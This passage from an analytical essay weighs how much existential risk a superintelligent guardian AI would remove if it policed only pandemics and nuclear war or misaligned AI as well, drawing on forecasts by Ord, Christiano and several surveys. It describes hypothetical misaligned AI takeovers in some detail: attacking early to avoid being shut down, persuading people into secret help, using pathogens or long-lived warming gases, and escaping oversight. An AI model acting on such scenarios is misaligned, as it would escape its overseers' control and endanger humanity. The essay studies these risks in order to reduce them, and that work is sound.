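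These arguments apply to the arsenals that exist now. A reader of *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction* agreed with its conclusion but warned that a new arms race could change it. The world had more than 70,000 nuclear weapons at the height of the Cold War. It is much richer now, and the United States spends about a thirtieth of its income on its armed forces, compared with a tenth in the 1950s and 1960s, so the great powers could afford far larger arsenals.

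### Why the hazards rank differently by severity

Nuclear war accounts for most of the short list's risk of mass death because the weapons already exist and one bad decision could lead to their use. In the 2022 tournament, it made up 83% of the list's catastrophe risk in the superforecasters' forecasts and 73% in the experts'. No known pathogen could be relied on to kill a tenth of humanity, so an attacker would first have to make a new one.

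The damage from a nuclear war is limited by the number of warheads, the amount of flammable material in the cities they hit and the distance to the nearest untouched country. A pathogen reproduces and spreads with travellers, and nobody knows how deadly a future one could be. Anyone who accepts even a small chance of a pathogen with no practical limit will therefore think pandemics more likely than nuclear war to cause extinction, although nuclear war is more likely to kill a billion people.

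The superforecasters don't share that conclusion. They put only 12% of the short list's extinction risk in pandemics, while the tournament's experts put about two-thirds there and Ord puts 97% of the list's existential risk there. The historical data support the superforecasters' view. Millett and Snyder-Beattie attribute a tenth of wars with over 5 billion deaths to bioweapons, which leaves nine-tenths for nuclear weapons. If a tenth of those nuclear wars also led to extinction, the risk would be about 0.045% a century, more than twice their figures for biological terrorism and warfare combined. The case for putting pandemics first therefore rests mainly on expectations about future biotechnology, which may well be right but are hard to judge from the past.

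### The case for collapse without recovery

People who expect recovery can point to the large number of survivors. Even after the worst famine in the models, the survivors would have books, tools, seeds and useful skills, so they would not have to rediscover farming or electricity. They could also take thousands of years to rebuild without losing much of humanity's long-term future.

The pessimistic case is that humanity could survive but not recover. Modern farming and medicine depend on fertiliser, fuel and machine parts from all over the world, so a famine could continue long after the sunlight returned. People have already used much of the coal and oil that was easiest to reach, which might make a second industrial revolution harder. A small, poor population would also be more exposed to the next drought, epidemic or war. The National Academies committee stressed that the effects on society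 depend on complex human behaviour, such as how trade networks respond to a shock, which climate models cannot predict.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie implicitly allow for this possibility by assuming that a tenth of biological attacks that kill over 5 billion people would lead to extinction. Applying the same fraction to the nuclear experts' 8% chance of a global catastrophe gives an existential risk of 0.8%, eight times Ord's estimate for nuclear war. This is probably too high, because a global catastrophe could kill far fewer than 5 billion people. Even a risk of 0.8% would raise the short list's share of the sum of Ord's rows only from 18% to 21%, because his estimate for misaligned AI is much larger.

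It makes a much bigger difference to the tournament's figures, which cover extinction but leave out most permanent collapses. Suppose that every global catastrophe short of extinction, whatever its cause, had the same chance of ending in permanent collapse. This is how the short list's share of the combined risk would change:

| Chance that a global catastrophe becomes a permanent collapse | Superforecasters | Experts |
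|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8% | 26% |
| 1% | 12% | 27% |
| 10% | 31% | 34% |

The superforecasters' share nearly quadruples because they expect nuclear war to cause so many of the catastrophes that fall short of extinction. A 10% chance of permanent collapse seems high for a disaster that might leave 90% of people alive, and even 1% may be too high. But someone who accepts the superforecasters' forecasts and doubts that civilisation would recover should value policing the short list considerably more than its 8% share of extinction risk suggests.

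## Misaligned AI and whether the list includes it

Misaligned AI is the largest entry in Ord's table, and the value of both lists depends heavily on it. The table below varies only his figure for existential risk from AI and treats the hazards as independent.

| Existential risk from AI | Short list removes | Extended list removes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37% | 37% |
| 1% | 33% | 43% |
| 5% | 23% | 59% |
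| 10% (Ord) | 16% | 69% |
| 25% | 8% | 83% |
| 50% | 3% | 90% |

If AI poses no risk, the two lists are equally good. If the risk from AI is 50%, the extended list removes nine-tenths of existential risk and the short list almost none, although the risks from pathogens and warheads are the same in every row. Anyone deciding whether a short list is enough therefore needs a view on how much risk AI poses, even if the guardian may never act against it.

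### Christiano's breakdown

Most published estimates of AI risk are single numbers, which don't separate the danger of AI taking control from the danger of people fighting with better weapons. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, separated the two in 2023. He gave a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building AI capable enough to make human labour obsolete.

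| What goes wrong | Christiano's estimate | Would the short list prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| An AI that humans built takes over | 15% | Only if it needs a listed weapon |
| That AI doesn't take over, but a smarter one that it builds does | 7% | Only if it needs a listed weapon |
| Most people die in some other way, such as a more destructive war or terrorism | 9% | In some cases |
| Humanity ruins its future in some other way | 15% | No |
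| **Total** | **46%** | |

The short list could cover at most 9 of the 46 points, about a fifth, leaving aside takeovers that depend on a listed weapon. The real figure is probably lower, because armies might also kill most people with drones or weapons nobody has invented yet. The extended list could cover up to 31 points, or 67%, which is close to the 69% from Ord's table. Neither list covers the remaining 15 points, which include people creating a permanent dystopia, making unwise commitments or driving themselves crazy.

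The short list looks better if only deaths count. Christiano put the chance that most people die within those ten years at 20%, with 11 points from takeover and 9 from other causes. The list could then cover up to 9 of the 20 points, or 45% of the risk. Counting only deaths leaves out half of his takeover risk and the last 15 points, which don't involve mass death on that scale.

Christiano warned readers not to rely on these numbers, saying that they had half a significant figure and that he might say 33% one day and 66% the next. Only the 15% for human-built AI had much to do with his own research. Swings in the total matter less for the share, which stays at about a fifth if every part rises or falls by the same proportion.

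Christiano's figures also assume that people will try to prevent a takeover. If nobody tried, he would raise the 15% to about 50%. One reader thought disaster was at least 95% likely without an effective response, because aligning a powerful AI seemed somewhat harder than building one. Christiano replied that he had very little idea how hard the problem was and that no argument had yet persuaded him that takeover was the strong default outcome.

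### What counts as an AI catastrophe

Blocking misaligned AI would not necessarily remove everything that forecasters include under AI. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, asked researchers in AI safety and governance which scenarios were likeliest. In August 2020 they wrote to 135 people and received 75 replies. Respondents had to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, then give the probability of each of these explanations:

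- A single hostile AI quickly became capable of dominating the world.
- Many AI systems had accidentally learned to seek influence, and humans died out or lost all control once those systems were capable enough.
- AI systems pursued goals that were easy to measure instead of what people cared about, and humanity permanently lost some of its influence.
- Developments in AI led to a catastrophic war between humans, perhaps a nuclear one.
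- Someone deliberately misused AI outside such a war.

The median answer for each of the five scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20%. The first three scenarios involve misaligned AI, and the median respondent gave them 50% in total. On this view, roughly half of AI risk comes from something other than misaligned AI.

If Ord's 10% includes all these scenarios in the same proportions, a guardian that stopped only misaligned AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war would remove about 43% of total existential risk, not 69%. The guardian would also stop some of the wars and misuse, because they would involve listed weapons. War and misuse make up roughly a quarter of AI risk in the survey. If all of that quarter depended on pathogens or nuclear weapons, the extended list's share would rise to 56%.

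The respondents had little confidence in their answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. Clarke pointed out that the scenarios overlap and that some kinds of international cooperation would probably make both war and misalignment less likely.

Others have divided AI risk in a similar way. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, Aird distinguishes AI that ignores its operators' wishes, AI that tries to follow them but makes a disastrous mistake, AI that serves a malicious operator, and AI that gives people what they think they want rather than what they value. Aird tentatively thought that all four might matter and that none outweighed the other three combined. The entrants to a 2023 essay contest on AI risk estimated that, if advanced AI arrives by 2070, there is a 5.7% chance of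 an existential catastrophe from losing control of AI and a 6.0% chance of one from AI that people still control. They thought disasters under human control were almost twice as likely overall but less likely to be permanent.

### Current estimates

A more recent survey covers total risk but doesn't divide it by cause. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 people who let the organisers publish their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. Half of the answers lay between 14% and 50%, and the range was 5% to 95%.

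If 25% is right for total existential risk and Ord is right about pandemics and nuclear war, the short list covers at most 14% of the total. But the two definitions don't quite match. Some attendees said that disempowerment wouldn't necessarily be a catastrophe if the future still reflects human values, and one put extinction alone below 10%. Another expected most of the danger to come from indirect effects of technology, such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapsed.

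Most of these people had chosen to work on existential risk because they already thought it was high. One critic guessed that the circles they came from represented only about 30% of thinking on the subject. The critic also objected that the organisers had asked attendees to read essays promoting some of the views the survey then measured. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered the survey before reading the essays. The survey is good evidence of what this community believes, but it can't show what a typical AI researcher would say.

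Attendees also said where the field should direct more effort. Forty-three of the 59 wanted more work on people using AI to seize power, while the average answer on misaligned AI leaned slightly towards less work. Some may have thought misaligned AI already received enough attention, so this doesn't show that they considered it the smaller danger. But an AI that loyally helped a dictator would not be misaligned in the sense used for the extended list, so adding misaligned AI to the mandate would not address that risk.

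### Reasons for low estimates

Individual researchers' estimates of the risk range from effectively zero (the AI pioneer Yann LeCun) to 99% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy). Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that their beliefs formed two clusters. One group saw AI as a tool that people can control, and the other expected advanced AI to become an agent that people can't control.

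In Field's survey, 42% of all respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence was too far away to worry about, 37% that future AI would be a tool without goals of its own, and 35% that people could always turn off a badly behaved AI. Yet 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only about a tenth of the people Field invited took part.

The least worried experts were also the least familiar with research on AI safety. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. It is the idea that AIs with very different goals would all find it useful to protect themselves and gain power. The link between worry and familiarity might exist because some people dismiss arguments they haven't read, or because people who find the arguments weak don't bother to study them.

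Ord's estimate covers a whole century, so the belief that advanced AI is far off is a poor reason for a low estimate here. Attendees at the 2026 summit, though an unusual group, also gave a median date of 2033 for AI that could fully automate more than 90% of jobs. The claim that people could turn off a dangerous AI is harder to dismiss, because a takeover requires their efforts to stop it to fail.

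A RAND team looked for ways AI could kill everyone and identified four demanding conditions. Vermeer writes in Scientific American that an AI would fail unless it had the goal of causing extinction, control of the relevant physical systems, enough persuasion and secrecy to enlist human help, and the ability to keep operating after society collapsed. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly create such an AI, perhaps by accident. These conditions apply only to extinction, and an AI could permanently take control of the future without wanting anyone dead.

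Fodor (2020), in *Critical review of The Precipice*, reached his figure of 0.05% for AI by multiplying a chain of steps that all had to go wrong. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, turn this approach around and ask what would have to go right. They describe four ways for humanity to survive:

- Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful. This has to overcome the recent pace of progress and the money and talent behind it.
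- Humanity bans research on more powerful AI. Every important country would have to resist the benefits of continuing.
- Powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity. The difficulty is that humans and AI might compete for resources, and humans plan to control it.
- People reliably detect and disable dangerous AI. The more powerful AI becomes, the more reliable their methods have to be.

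Humanity needs only one of these four to work, so the risk is the chance that they all fail. If each fails 56% of the time after the earlier ones have failed, the risk is about 10%, which is Ord's figure. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% corresponds to a failure rate of about 25% at each stage, and Fodor's 0.05% to about 15%.

Someone with a low estimate therefore doesn't have to be certain of any single protection, but does have to trust the later ones even after the earlier ones have failed. The earlier ones might have failed because governments were reckless or competition was intense, and either would weaken oversight too. Cappelen and his co-authors conclude that ruling out any significant risk would take unreasonable confidence. Their definition of doom includes humans losing the ability to make meaningful choices, and they look ahead a few thousand years, so their results can't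 be compared directly with estimates of extinction by 2100.

### Takeovers that use a listed weapon

If a misaligned AI tried to take control with an engineered virus or nuclear weapons, a guardian with either list would stop it, so policing the short list would remove some of the risk in the AI entry.

How much risk from misaligned AI this policing would remove depends on whether the AI has another way to succeed. In an online discussion of this question, one participant started from a 70% chance of AI takeover. They estimated that a quarter of this risk came from AIs that would have to act early in a period of very rapid AI progress, and that about a third of those AIs would choose a bioweapon. Multiplying these gives about 6%, which the participant raised to 8% to allow for more advanced AIs that might also use biology.

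The argument against a larger figure is that an AI blocked from using biology would keep improving itself until some other method worked. The participant doubted that this would always be possible, because the AI would have its own alignment problem. A smarter successor might not share its goals, so the AI might prefer to try to take over before building one. Making takeover harder would also give people more time to notice that something was wrong.

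Others thought 8% was too high. One argued that the AI would find it easier to persuade a company or government to trust it than to make a bioweapon, keep a group of human followers alive through the collapse and rebuild civilisation with them. Another thought an AI could align its successors more easily than humans had aligned the AI, by devoting more resources to the problem. If humans devote 3% of their resources to safety and the AI can devote up to 50%, it would have about a 60% chance of succeeding where they had failed, given very wide uncertainty about how much is needed. That could reduce the risk through biology to 2% or 3%.

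On these figures, between about 4% and 11% of takeover risk depends on a pathogen. Applying the same proportions to Ord's table raises the short list's share from 16% to between 18% and 22%. If half of takeover risk depended on listed weapons, the share would be 43%, but none of the participants suggested a proportion near half.

Blocking a weapon would be most likely to stop a misaligned AI that attacked early. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* gives several reasons why a misaligned AI might attack even with a poor chance of success. It might expect people to shut it down otherwise, overestimate its own abilities, or want something less than control of the whole world. Such an AI would probably have fewer alternatives to the blocked weapon than one that waited until it was far stronger.

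RAND's results include a threat that the short list doesn't cover. Some industrial gases warm the planet much more than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. According to Vermeer, a few hundred million tonnes, less than the plastic people produce each year, would make the whole Earth uninhabitable for humans. An AI would have to hide the production from international monitoring. A guardian with a two-item mandate could see the factories operating but would have no authority to stop them.

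Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* goes further and argues that an AI in control wouldn't need any special weapon. It could order some people to kill others, as happened in past genocides, which used simple technology, and it would have billions of years to carry out its plans. If this is right, blocking weapons helps only before the AI gains control, because once it has control, the existential catastrophe has already happened.

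### What an aligned guardian's existence implies

The calculation so far assumes that humanity has a guardian from the start of the century, but it leaves the AI entry at 10%. The guardian is itself a superintelligent AI, and it can protect people only if its makers managed to align it. So in any world with a working guardian, part of the danger in the AI entry has already passed.

The most generous assumption is that misaligned AI poses no remaining risk. With AI set to zero in Ord's table, total existential risk is 8.7%, and policing the short list reduces it to 5.5%, a cut of about 37%. Christiano's estimates give a similar result. Without his 22 percentage points for AI takeover, 24 points remain, and the short list could cover up to 9 of them, or 38%. The similarity is a coincidence, since Ord and Christiano were estimating different things.

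Setting the AI risk to zero is too generous, though. If a guardian exists, people have built superintelligence, so scientific barriers and bans can no longer be reasons why AI might never become dangerous. Ord's 10% estimate allows for a 50% chance that nobody builds such an AI this century. Given that somebody has, the starting risk doubles to 20%.

Some of that 20% risk comes before the first aligned superintelligence and some comes after it. Suppose a quarter comes after. Then disaster happens before it in 15 cases out of 100 and after it in 5 of the other 85, so the remaining risk is 5.9%. The next table repeats this calculation with different splits and puts each result into Ord's table.

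| Part of AI risk that comes after the first aligned superintelligence | AI risk that remains | Short list removes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 37% |
| A tenth | 2.4% | 29% |
| A quarter | 5.9% | 22% |
| Half | 11.1% | 15% |

If half of the danger comes later, an aligned guardian doesn't raise the short list's share at all. Christiano's figures suggest that a substantial part does come later. He put a 7% probability on cases in which the first powerful AI doesn't take over but a smarter one built by AI does. That is about 8% of the cases in which humanity survives the first stage. Using 8% in Ord's table gives the short list a share of about 18%. This is only a rough guide, because an AI that doesn't take over isn't necessarily aligned, but it makes 37% look more like an upper limit than a best estimate.

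Other risks may also partly pass before a guardian exists. If they all shrank in the same proportion, the share would hardly change, but pandemic risk might not follow that pattern. According to *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026), AI could produce a century's worth of biological progress in a decade, giving a malicious scientist the knowledge to make an extinction-level pathogen by 2036. One reader objected that AI could also speed up efforts to keep biological research safe, and another guessed that even governments with a budget of around $100 million had been able to make such a pathogen for decades. But the guardian could not prevent any outbreak that happened before it was ready.

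The risk that the first superintelligence is misaligned doesn't affect the choice between a short and an extended mandate, because neither would ever take effect in that case. It does matter when estimating how much of today's existential risk a guardian would remove, because a guardian can't remove any risk if nobody survives to switch it on.

### Rivals built later

*Success without dignity*, an essay on how humanity might avoid an AI catastrophe, divides the work after the first alignment success into two tasks, stopping misaligned AI at roughly the human level and keeping AI aligned as it becomes more capable than people. A guardian far more capable than people has stayed aligned so far, though it could still fail later. Other developers may not have managed either task.

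A method that works for one company may not work for another, which may have less skill, less time or no wish to pay for safety. The 2026 essay on biological risks similarly argues that even if the leading company gets its safeguards right, at least one competitor probably won't. Each new system people build adds another chance for something to go wrong.

The night-watchman proposal would address this by having the guardian block or audit training runs that might produce a rival. A guardian limited to the short list would have to let the training finish. It could act if the new AI tried to release a pathogen or launch a missile, but not if the AI won over a government, bought up an economy or gradually took over the systems people depend on. By the time such a rival tried to use a listed weapon, it might be strong enough to fight the guardian.

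The boundary between the two lists may be hard to maintain. *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* argues that AI can speed up biology without increasing the danger only if it controls everyone's ability to use the results, which might mean that humans stop doing science. A guardian with a strict duty to prevent every engineered pandemic would then have good reason to supervise any AI that could design a pathogen, including any general superintelligence. One reader thought narrower measures would help a lot, such as directing AI towards defence and building monitoring systems that look only for biological threats. If those measures are enough, the guardian can leave AI development alone, but otherwise its makers will have to give it some authority over AI so that it can prevent pandemics.

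## Loss of human values and control through competition

Humanity could lose its future even if a guardian blocked every hazard on the extended list. One way this could happen is competitive value erosion, which has four steps:

1. Many people, companies or states compete for the same resources.
2. Some of them give up something valuable but costly, such as leisure, honesty or human control over decisions.
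3. The savings let them grow faster than their rivals.
4. The rivals either copy them or end up with a shrinking share of the world.

If this goes on long enough, the value disappears or survives only on the margins. That can happen even if nobody wants it, because each choice may be sensible given what everyone else is doing.

The spread of farming is a possible precedent. Farming can feed far more people from the same area of land than hunting and gathering can, so farming societies could displace their neighbours even if the average farmer ate worse and worked harder. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi and the host discuss whether this counts as an example.

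### Two groups growing at different rates

Suppose that 99% of the world's wealth belongs to people who keep some costly value, and that their wealth grows by 2% a year. The other 1% belongs to people who have dropped the value, and their wealth grows by 3%. The second fortune divided by the first is then:

ratio after t years = (1 ÷ 99) × (1.03 ÷ 1.02)ᵗ

The table shows how much of the world's wealth ends up with the people who dropped the value, in this case and in two variations. In the first variation, the owners of 1% of the keepers' wealth drop the value each year to copy their more successful rivals. In the second, nobody copies, but dropping the value raises growth to 12%, as it might if companies let AI make decisions without waiting for people.

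| Time | 3% against 2% | 3% against 2%, with copying | 12% against 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 50 years | 1.6% | 47% | 52% |
| 100 years | 2.6% | 76% | 99% |
| 500 years | 57% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

A small difference in growth has little effect over the 100 years that Ord's estimates cover. Copying or a large advantage could make the value rare within a lifetime. Anyone who thinks competition is an existential risk this century therefore has to expect at least one of these, and advanced AI might bring both.

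In the simplest case, the people who keep the value are about 20,000 times richer after 500 years, even though they by then own less than half of everything. Real resources would run out long before that, and the two groups would then compete for the same land and energy.

### Bostrom's evolutionary scenarios

*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes two ways this process could end badly while technology advanced and wealth grew. Both involve uploads, human minds running on computers. Uploads could copy themselves almost instantly, so their population might double within days, and selection that takes many generations in animals could happen very quickly.

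In one scenario, uploads outsource more and more of their own thinking. An upload doesn't need to know arithmetic if it can hire a specialised module to do it, and it then hires other modules to handle language and personal decisions. Uploads that do this are more efficient and outcompete those that insist on doing everything themselves. The result could be an economy of extremely sophisticated modules with no conscious minds left to enjoy the wealth.

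In the other scenario, the workers remain conscious but do nothing but work. Love, humour, games and art helped people's ancestors survive and reproduce, but in future endless drudgery might serve those ends better.

Bostrom considers two reasons these scenarios might not happen. The first is that people today don't try to have as many descendants as possible, or men would donate to sperm banks as often as they could. He thinks this is because human desires haven't yet adapted to modern conditions, so it may be temporary. The second is that art and play might survive as ways of showing off, like a peacock's tail. But advanced minds might let auditors inspect them instead, much as lenders already trust bank statements more than expensive suits.

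He claims only that nobody should be confident that evolution leads somewhere good, not that either scenario is likely. He also thinks the result could be a disaster even if the losers survived with a shrinking share of the universe, because the winners would still use up matter and energy that could have supported better lives.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to AI and existing institutions. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they cannot function without people. People influence these systems most obviously by voting and shopping, but the systems' dependence on human work may matter more. AI that did the work better and more cheaply could weaken both kinds of influence, even if every AI did what its operator asked.

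In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy. If AI replaced most workers, people would earn and spend less, so companies would have less reason to make what people want. Competition would push companies to replace workers with AI, because a firm that waited for human approval would be slower than one that didn't.

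Governments need citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. States that live on oil revenue depend less on taxpayers and tend to be less responsive to them, and a state that lived on taxes from AI companies might be similar. An automated army would also never refuse an order to fire on a crowd.

Culture has had a weaker safeguard. Ideas that badly harmed their followers tended to disappear when the communities that held them failed, but ideas that spread between AI systems would no longer need human followers.

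Attempts to fix one of these systems can weaken another. For example, a government could tax AI companies and give the money to people who had lost their jobs. The government would then no longer depend on those people, even though they would rely on it for income.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable but lose their influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they may be unable to afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. Even relative disempowerment could be an existential catastrophe if it were permanent.

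Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes a related process that ends more abruptly. She contrasts decisive AI risk, such as a sudden takeover, with accumulative AI risk. In the accumulative case, smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption gradually weaken institutions until a modest shock causes a collapse from which civilisation cannot recover. She points out that Ord describes an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event, which draws attention away from slow processes.

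Gradual disempowerment can happen without a final shock. If there were one, and it happened to be an engineered pandemic or a nuclear strike, a guardian with the short list would prevent it. But a society that a modest shock could destroy would probably meet another one soon, such as a financial crash or a failed harvest. The guardian would give people time to repair their institutions, which would help only if they used it.

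### Lock-in by a lasting dictatorship

Competition erodes values when nobody is in control, but permanent control by one group would also be dangerous. Dictators have always needed people to carry out their orders. As Kulveit and colleagues point out, even a totalitarian government has to staff its security forces and fear a coup or an uprising. AI could do the work of those forces and detect a protest before it grew. An AI under the rulers' control would not build its own following or refuse an order on grounds of conscience. It could also keep enforcing a dictator's rules after the dictator died.

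Bostrom argues that only a singleton, a world order with a single decision-maker at the highest level, could control the evolution of future minds in the long run. A country that taxed mindless efficiency to protect more worthwhile ways of living would fall behind countries that didn't, and it might abandon the policy early because it expected this. A singleton would have no outside rivals, but Bostrom acknowledges that creating one could increase the risk of a permanent, global oppressive regime.

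The risk that competition erodes human values and the risk of lock-in are probably not independent, because a more centralised world would be less exposed to competition but more likely to fall under a permanent dictatorship.

### Shulman's reply

Carl Shulman, who studies humanity's long-term future, argued in 2012 that good values need not be a serious handicap in a race to settle space. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations that set out at the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill the universe with happy, interesting lives, and the Locusts only want to expand as fast as possible.

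Shulman answers that the Eudaimonians should expand almost exactly as the Locusts do until they reach the most distant galaxies they can, and only then start using their resources for good lives. Their self-copying probes would have to carry enormous amounts of software anyway. Instructions to create happy lives later might increase the storage needed by a billionth and slow the probes by about a trillionth. By the time the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind.

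The race also has an end, because the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies permanently out of reach. A tiny handicap therefore has only limited time to grow large enough to matter. In the example of the two groups, a yearly disadvantage of one part in a trillion would change the ratio of their fortunes by only 1% in 10 billion years.

This reply works only if the Eudaimonians have enough self-control to wait, their values do not change in the meantime, and they can defend the places they settle. Shulman thinks error-correcting codes could largely prevent accidental changes in a probe's instructions, but Bostrom worries that learning and growth could also change a mind's values in ways nobody predicted. One reader doubted that the Eudaimonians could defend their settlements without devoting all their resources to weapons.

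They must also be able to postpone acting on the values that put them at a competitive disadvantage, which is easier in space than on Earth. A family can save now and spend later, but a country that hands its army to AI for 50 years may not be able to take it back. Saving may not be enough either. Kulveit and colleagues cite English landowners, who had most of the wealth when the industrial revolution began and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

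The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses values that are harder to postpone in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025). He asks whether consciousness, beauty or preventing suffering might be inherently uncompetitive, even if researchers have learned to align AI. People who want to prevent suffering presumably want to prevent it during the expansion too, which could slow them down. A reader of the talk guessed that letting Locusts compete freely would reduce the future's expected value by only about 20%, because defenders would probably have the advantage in space.

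A loss of 20% is hard to fit into a calculation of existential risk, in which each future either is a catastrophe or isn't. Shulman notes that if the two civilisations divided the universe evenly without wasting any of it, the result could be half as good as one in which the Eudaimonians had everything. It isn't clear whether losing half of humanity's potential counts as destroying it.

### When changed values are a loss

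Some people don't see changing values as a problem. They expect their descendants to keep competing and to change their values as the world changes, as their ancestors did. Kulveit and colleagues themselves note that modern Western ideas about individual freedom would have seemed wrong or incomprehensible to many past cultures. People who are glad not to live by the values of a thousand years ago have some reason not to impose today's values on future generations.

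Bostrom partly agrees, since he wouldn't object to conscious machines replacing biological humans if the machines' lives went well. But this reply works only if the successors have experiences worth having. It would also help if values changed because people discovered better reasons. Growth alone is a poor guide to what is good. Bostrom gives the example of a plague that kills every mammal, which would show that the plague was fitter than the mammals but wouldn't make the outcome good.

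According to Kulveit and colleagues, the economist Robin Hanson thinks that cultures could drift towards practices that do catastrophic, but not necessarily existential, harm to human well-being. People who survive bad customs can sometimes replace them if they still control their own institutions.

### Coordination and resistance

People might also notice what was happening and stop it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, criticises Kulveit and Kasirzadeh for describing a slide towards catastrophe that meets no meaningful opposition. He says they include feedback that increases the danger but none that limits it. He uses the historian Alex Roland's image of technology as an open door, which people can decide not to walk through.

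Jedlička also stresses that people act on what they believe about a technology. A false rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail, and the expectation of powerful AI could similarly provoke a social upheaval, which he calls a social singularity, before the AI exists. This might lead to sensible limits on AI, but it might also cause serious conflict.

Kulveit and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They think companies that profit from AI will use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion. They also warn that if only some countries limit AI, people may end up with the least control in the most powerful economies. Resistance would therefore have to succeed in most of the powerful countries and start while governments still needed their citizens' work and taxes.

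Assadi's paper *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* says any of three conditions could, in principle, stop competition from deciding the future: a world government, strong cooperation between many states, or a strong advantage for defenders. If defence were easy enough, a society could grow more slowly than its neighbours and still keep them from conquering it. Assadi finds it hard to see how humanity could prevent competition from deciding the future if none of the three held. Bostrom claims that only a singleton would work, but his view is closer to Assadi's than it sounds because he counts a stable alliance of leading powers as a singleton.

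### How large this source of risk is

There are few separate estimates of how likely competition is to destroy humanity's potential. Ord includes dystopia in his estimate for other human-made risks, and Christiano's 15% for humanity ruining its future in some other way also combines several kinds of failure.

For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. Seven accepted the story of a takeover by misaligned AI to some degree, and two explicitly disagreed with it. Some instead emphasised gradual disempowerment, extreme inequality or the collapse of institutions. McLean warns against treating these numbers as a poll, because he did not cover every subject in every interview. He also chose people who already took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously.

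One of the few explicit estimates comes from the AI researcher Andrew Critch, quoted by Kulveit and colleagues. In 2024 he saw an additional 50% chance that humanity would gradually hand control of the Earth to AI in a way that led to extinction. He expected industries to automate until they could sustain an economy without humans. These industries might then kill everyone through pollution, resource depletion or war. He placed four-fifths of this probability between 2030 and 2040, but the estimate is one person's judgement about a process that nobody has observed.

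The next table adds a separate risk from competition and lock-in to Ord's table and treats all hazards as independent. Some of this risk may already be in his rows for AI and other human-made risks, so the first column gives only the part he left out.

| Added risk from competition and lock-in | Short list removes | Extended list removes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16% | 69% |
| 1% | 15% | 66% |
| 5% | 13% | 54% |
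| 15% | 8% | 35% |
| 50% | 2% | 10% |

An added risk of 15% would roughly halve the share of total risk that policing either list removes. The extended list's share would fall by far more percentage points because it started out covering most of the total. Anyone who thinks policing the extended list would make humanity fairly safe therefore has to believe both that the guardian would do its job and that competition and lock-in add little to Ord's estimates.

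### Whether enforced peace would help

A guardian might reduce this risk indirectly by making states less afraid of each other. Kulveit and colleagues list competition between states as a major reason for governments to hand decisions to AI. They also cite a 2024 study by MacInnes and co-authors, who argue that competition strongly affects how well states treat their people, because states have to adopt whatever is effective, whether or not it is good for the people. If fear of invasion is the main pressure, a guardian that prevented invasions could let countries keep slower, more humane institutions.

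Policing the short list wouldn't do this, since conventional invasions would still be possible. It might even increase the pressure. A country with a weaker economy can now deter a stronger one with fairly few nuclear warheads. If the guardian made those warheads useless, the country would need a conventional army that could match its rival's, and probably as much military AI as it could afford.

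The night watchman would also prevent conventional invasions, but companies would still compete for customers and investors. Governments would still have non-military reasons to use AI, such as cheaper administration and closer control over their citizens. A commenter on *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* pointed out that war is currently the last resort in international disputes, so if it were banned, the choice of replacement would be very important. If states kept what they already owned, the richest would have the strongest position in negotiations, and states that fell behind economically would still be worse off.

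Peace could also protect bad governments. Foreign armies have overthrown some dictators, and a guardian that stopped every invasion would prevent this. The need for willing soldiers has also encouraged governments to give their people education and political rights. Peace would remove that incentive, though automated armies might eventually remove it anyway.

These side effects could matter more than anything the guardian does directly. Suppose that competition and lock-in add 15% to the risks in Ord's table, bringing the total to 30.2%. Policing the short list would by itself reduce the total to 27.7%, removing 8% of all existential risk. If the guardian's presence also halved the added risk, the total would fall to 21.3%, a reduction of 29%. But if its presence raised the added risk from 15% to about 18%, humanity would be no safer than before.

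### What a mandate would need

A guardian that could stop any major power from starting a war might also have enough power to control this competition. Bostrom lists an overwhelmingly powerful superintelligent machine as one possible form of a singleton. But a limited mandate would stop the guardian from using its power to control the competition.

The guardian would need a mandate over ordinary economic life to address the erosion of human values through competition. Bostrom suggests taxing outsourcing and subsidising minds that live worthwhile lives, which would cost less than banning efficient but mindless systems. He would allow many of these systems because they could be useful or harmless. Kulveit and colleagues discuss requiring human oversight of critical decisions, limiting what AI systems can own and taxing the revenue they generate. They expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly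 stopgaps, because companies gain more by evading such rules as the rules become more costly.

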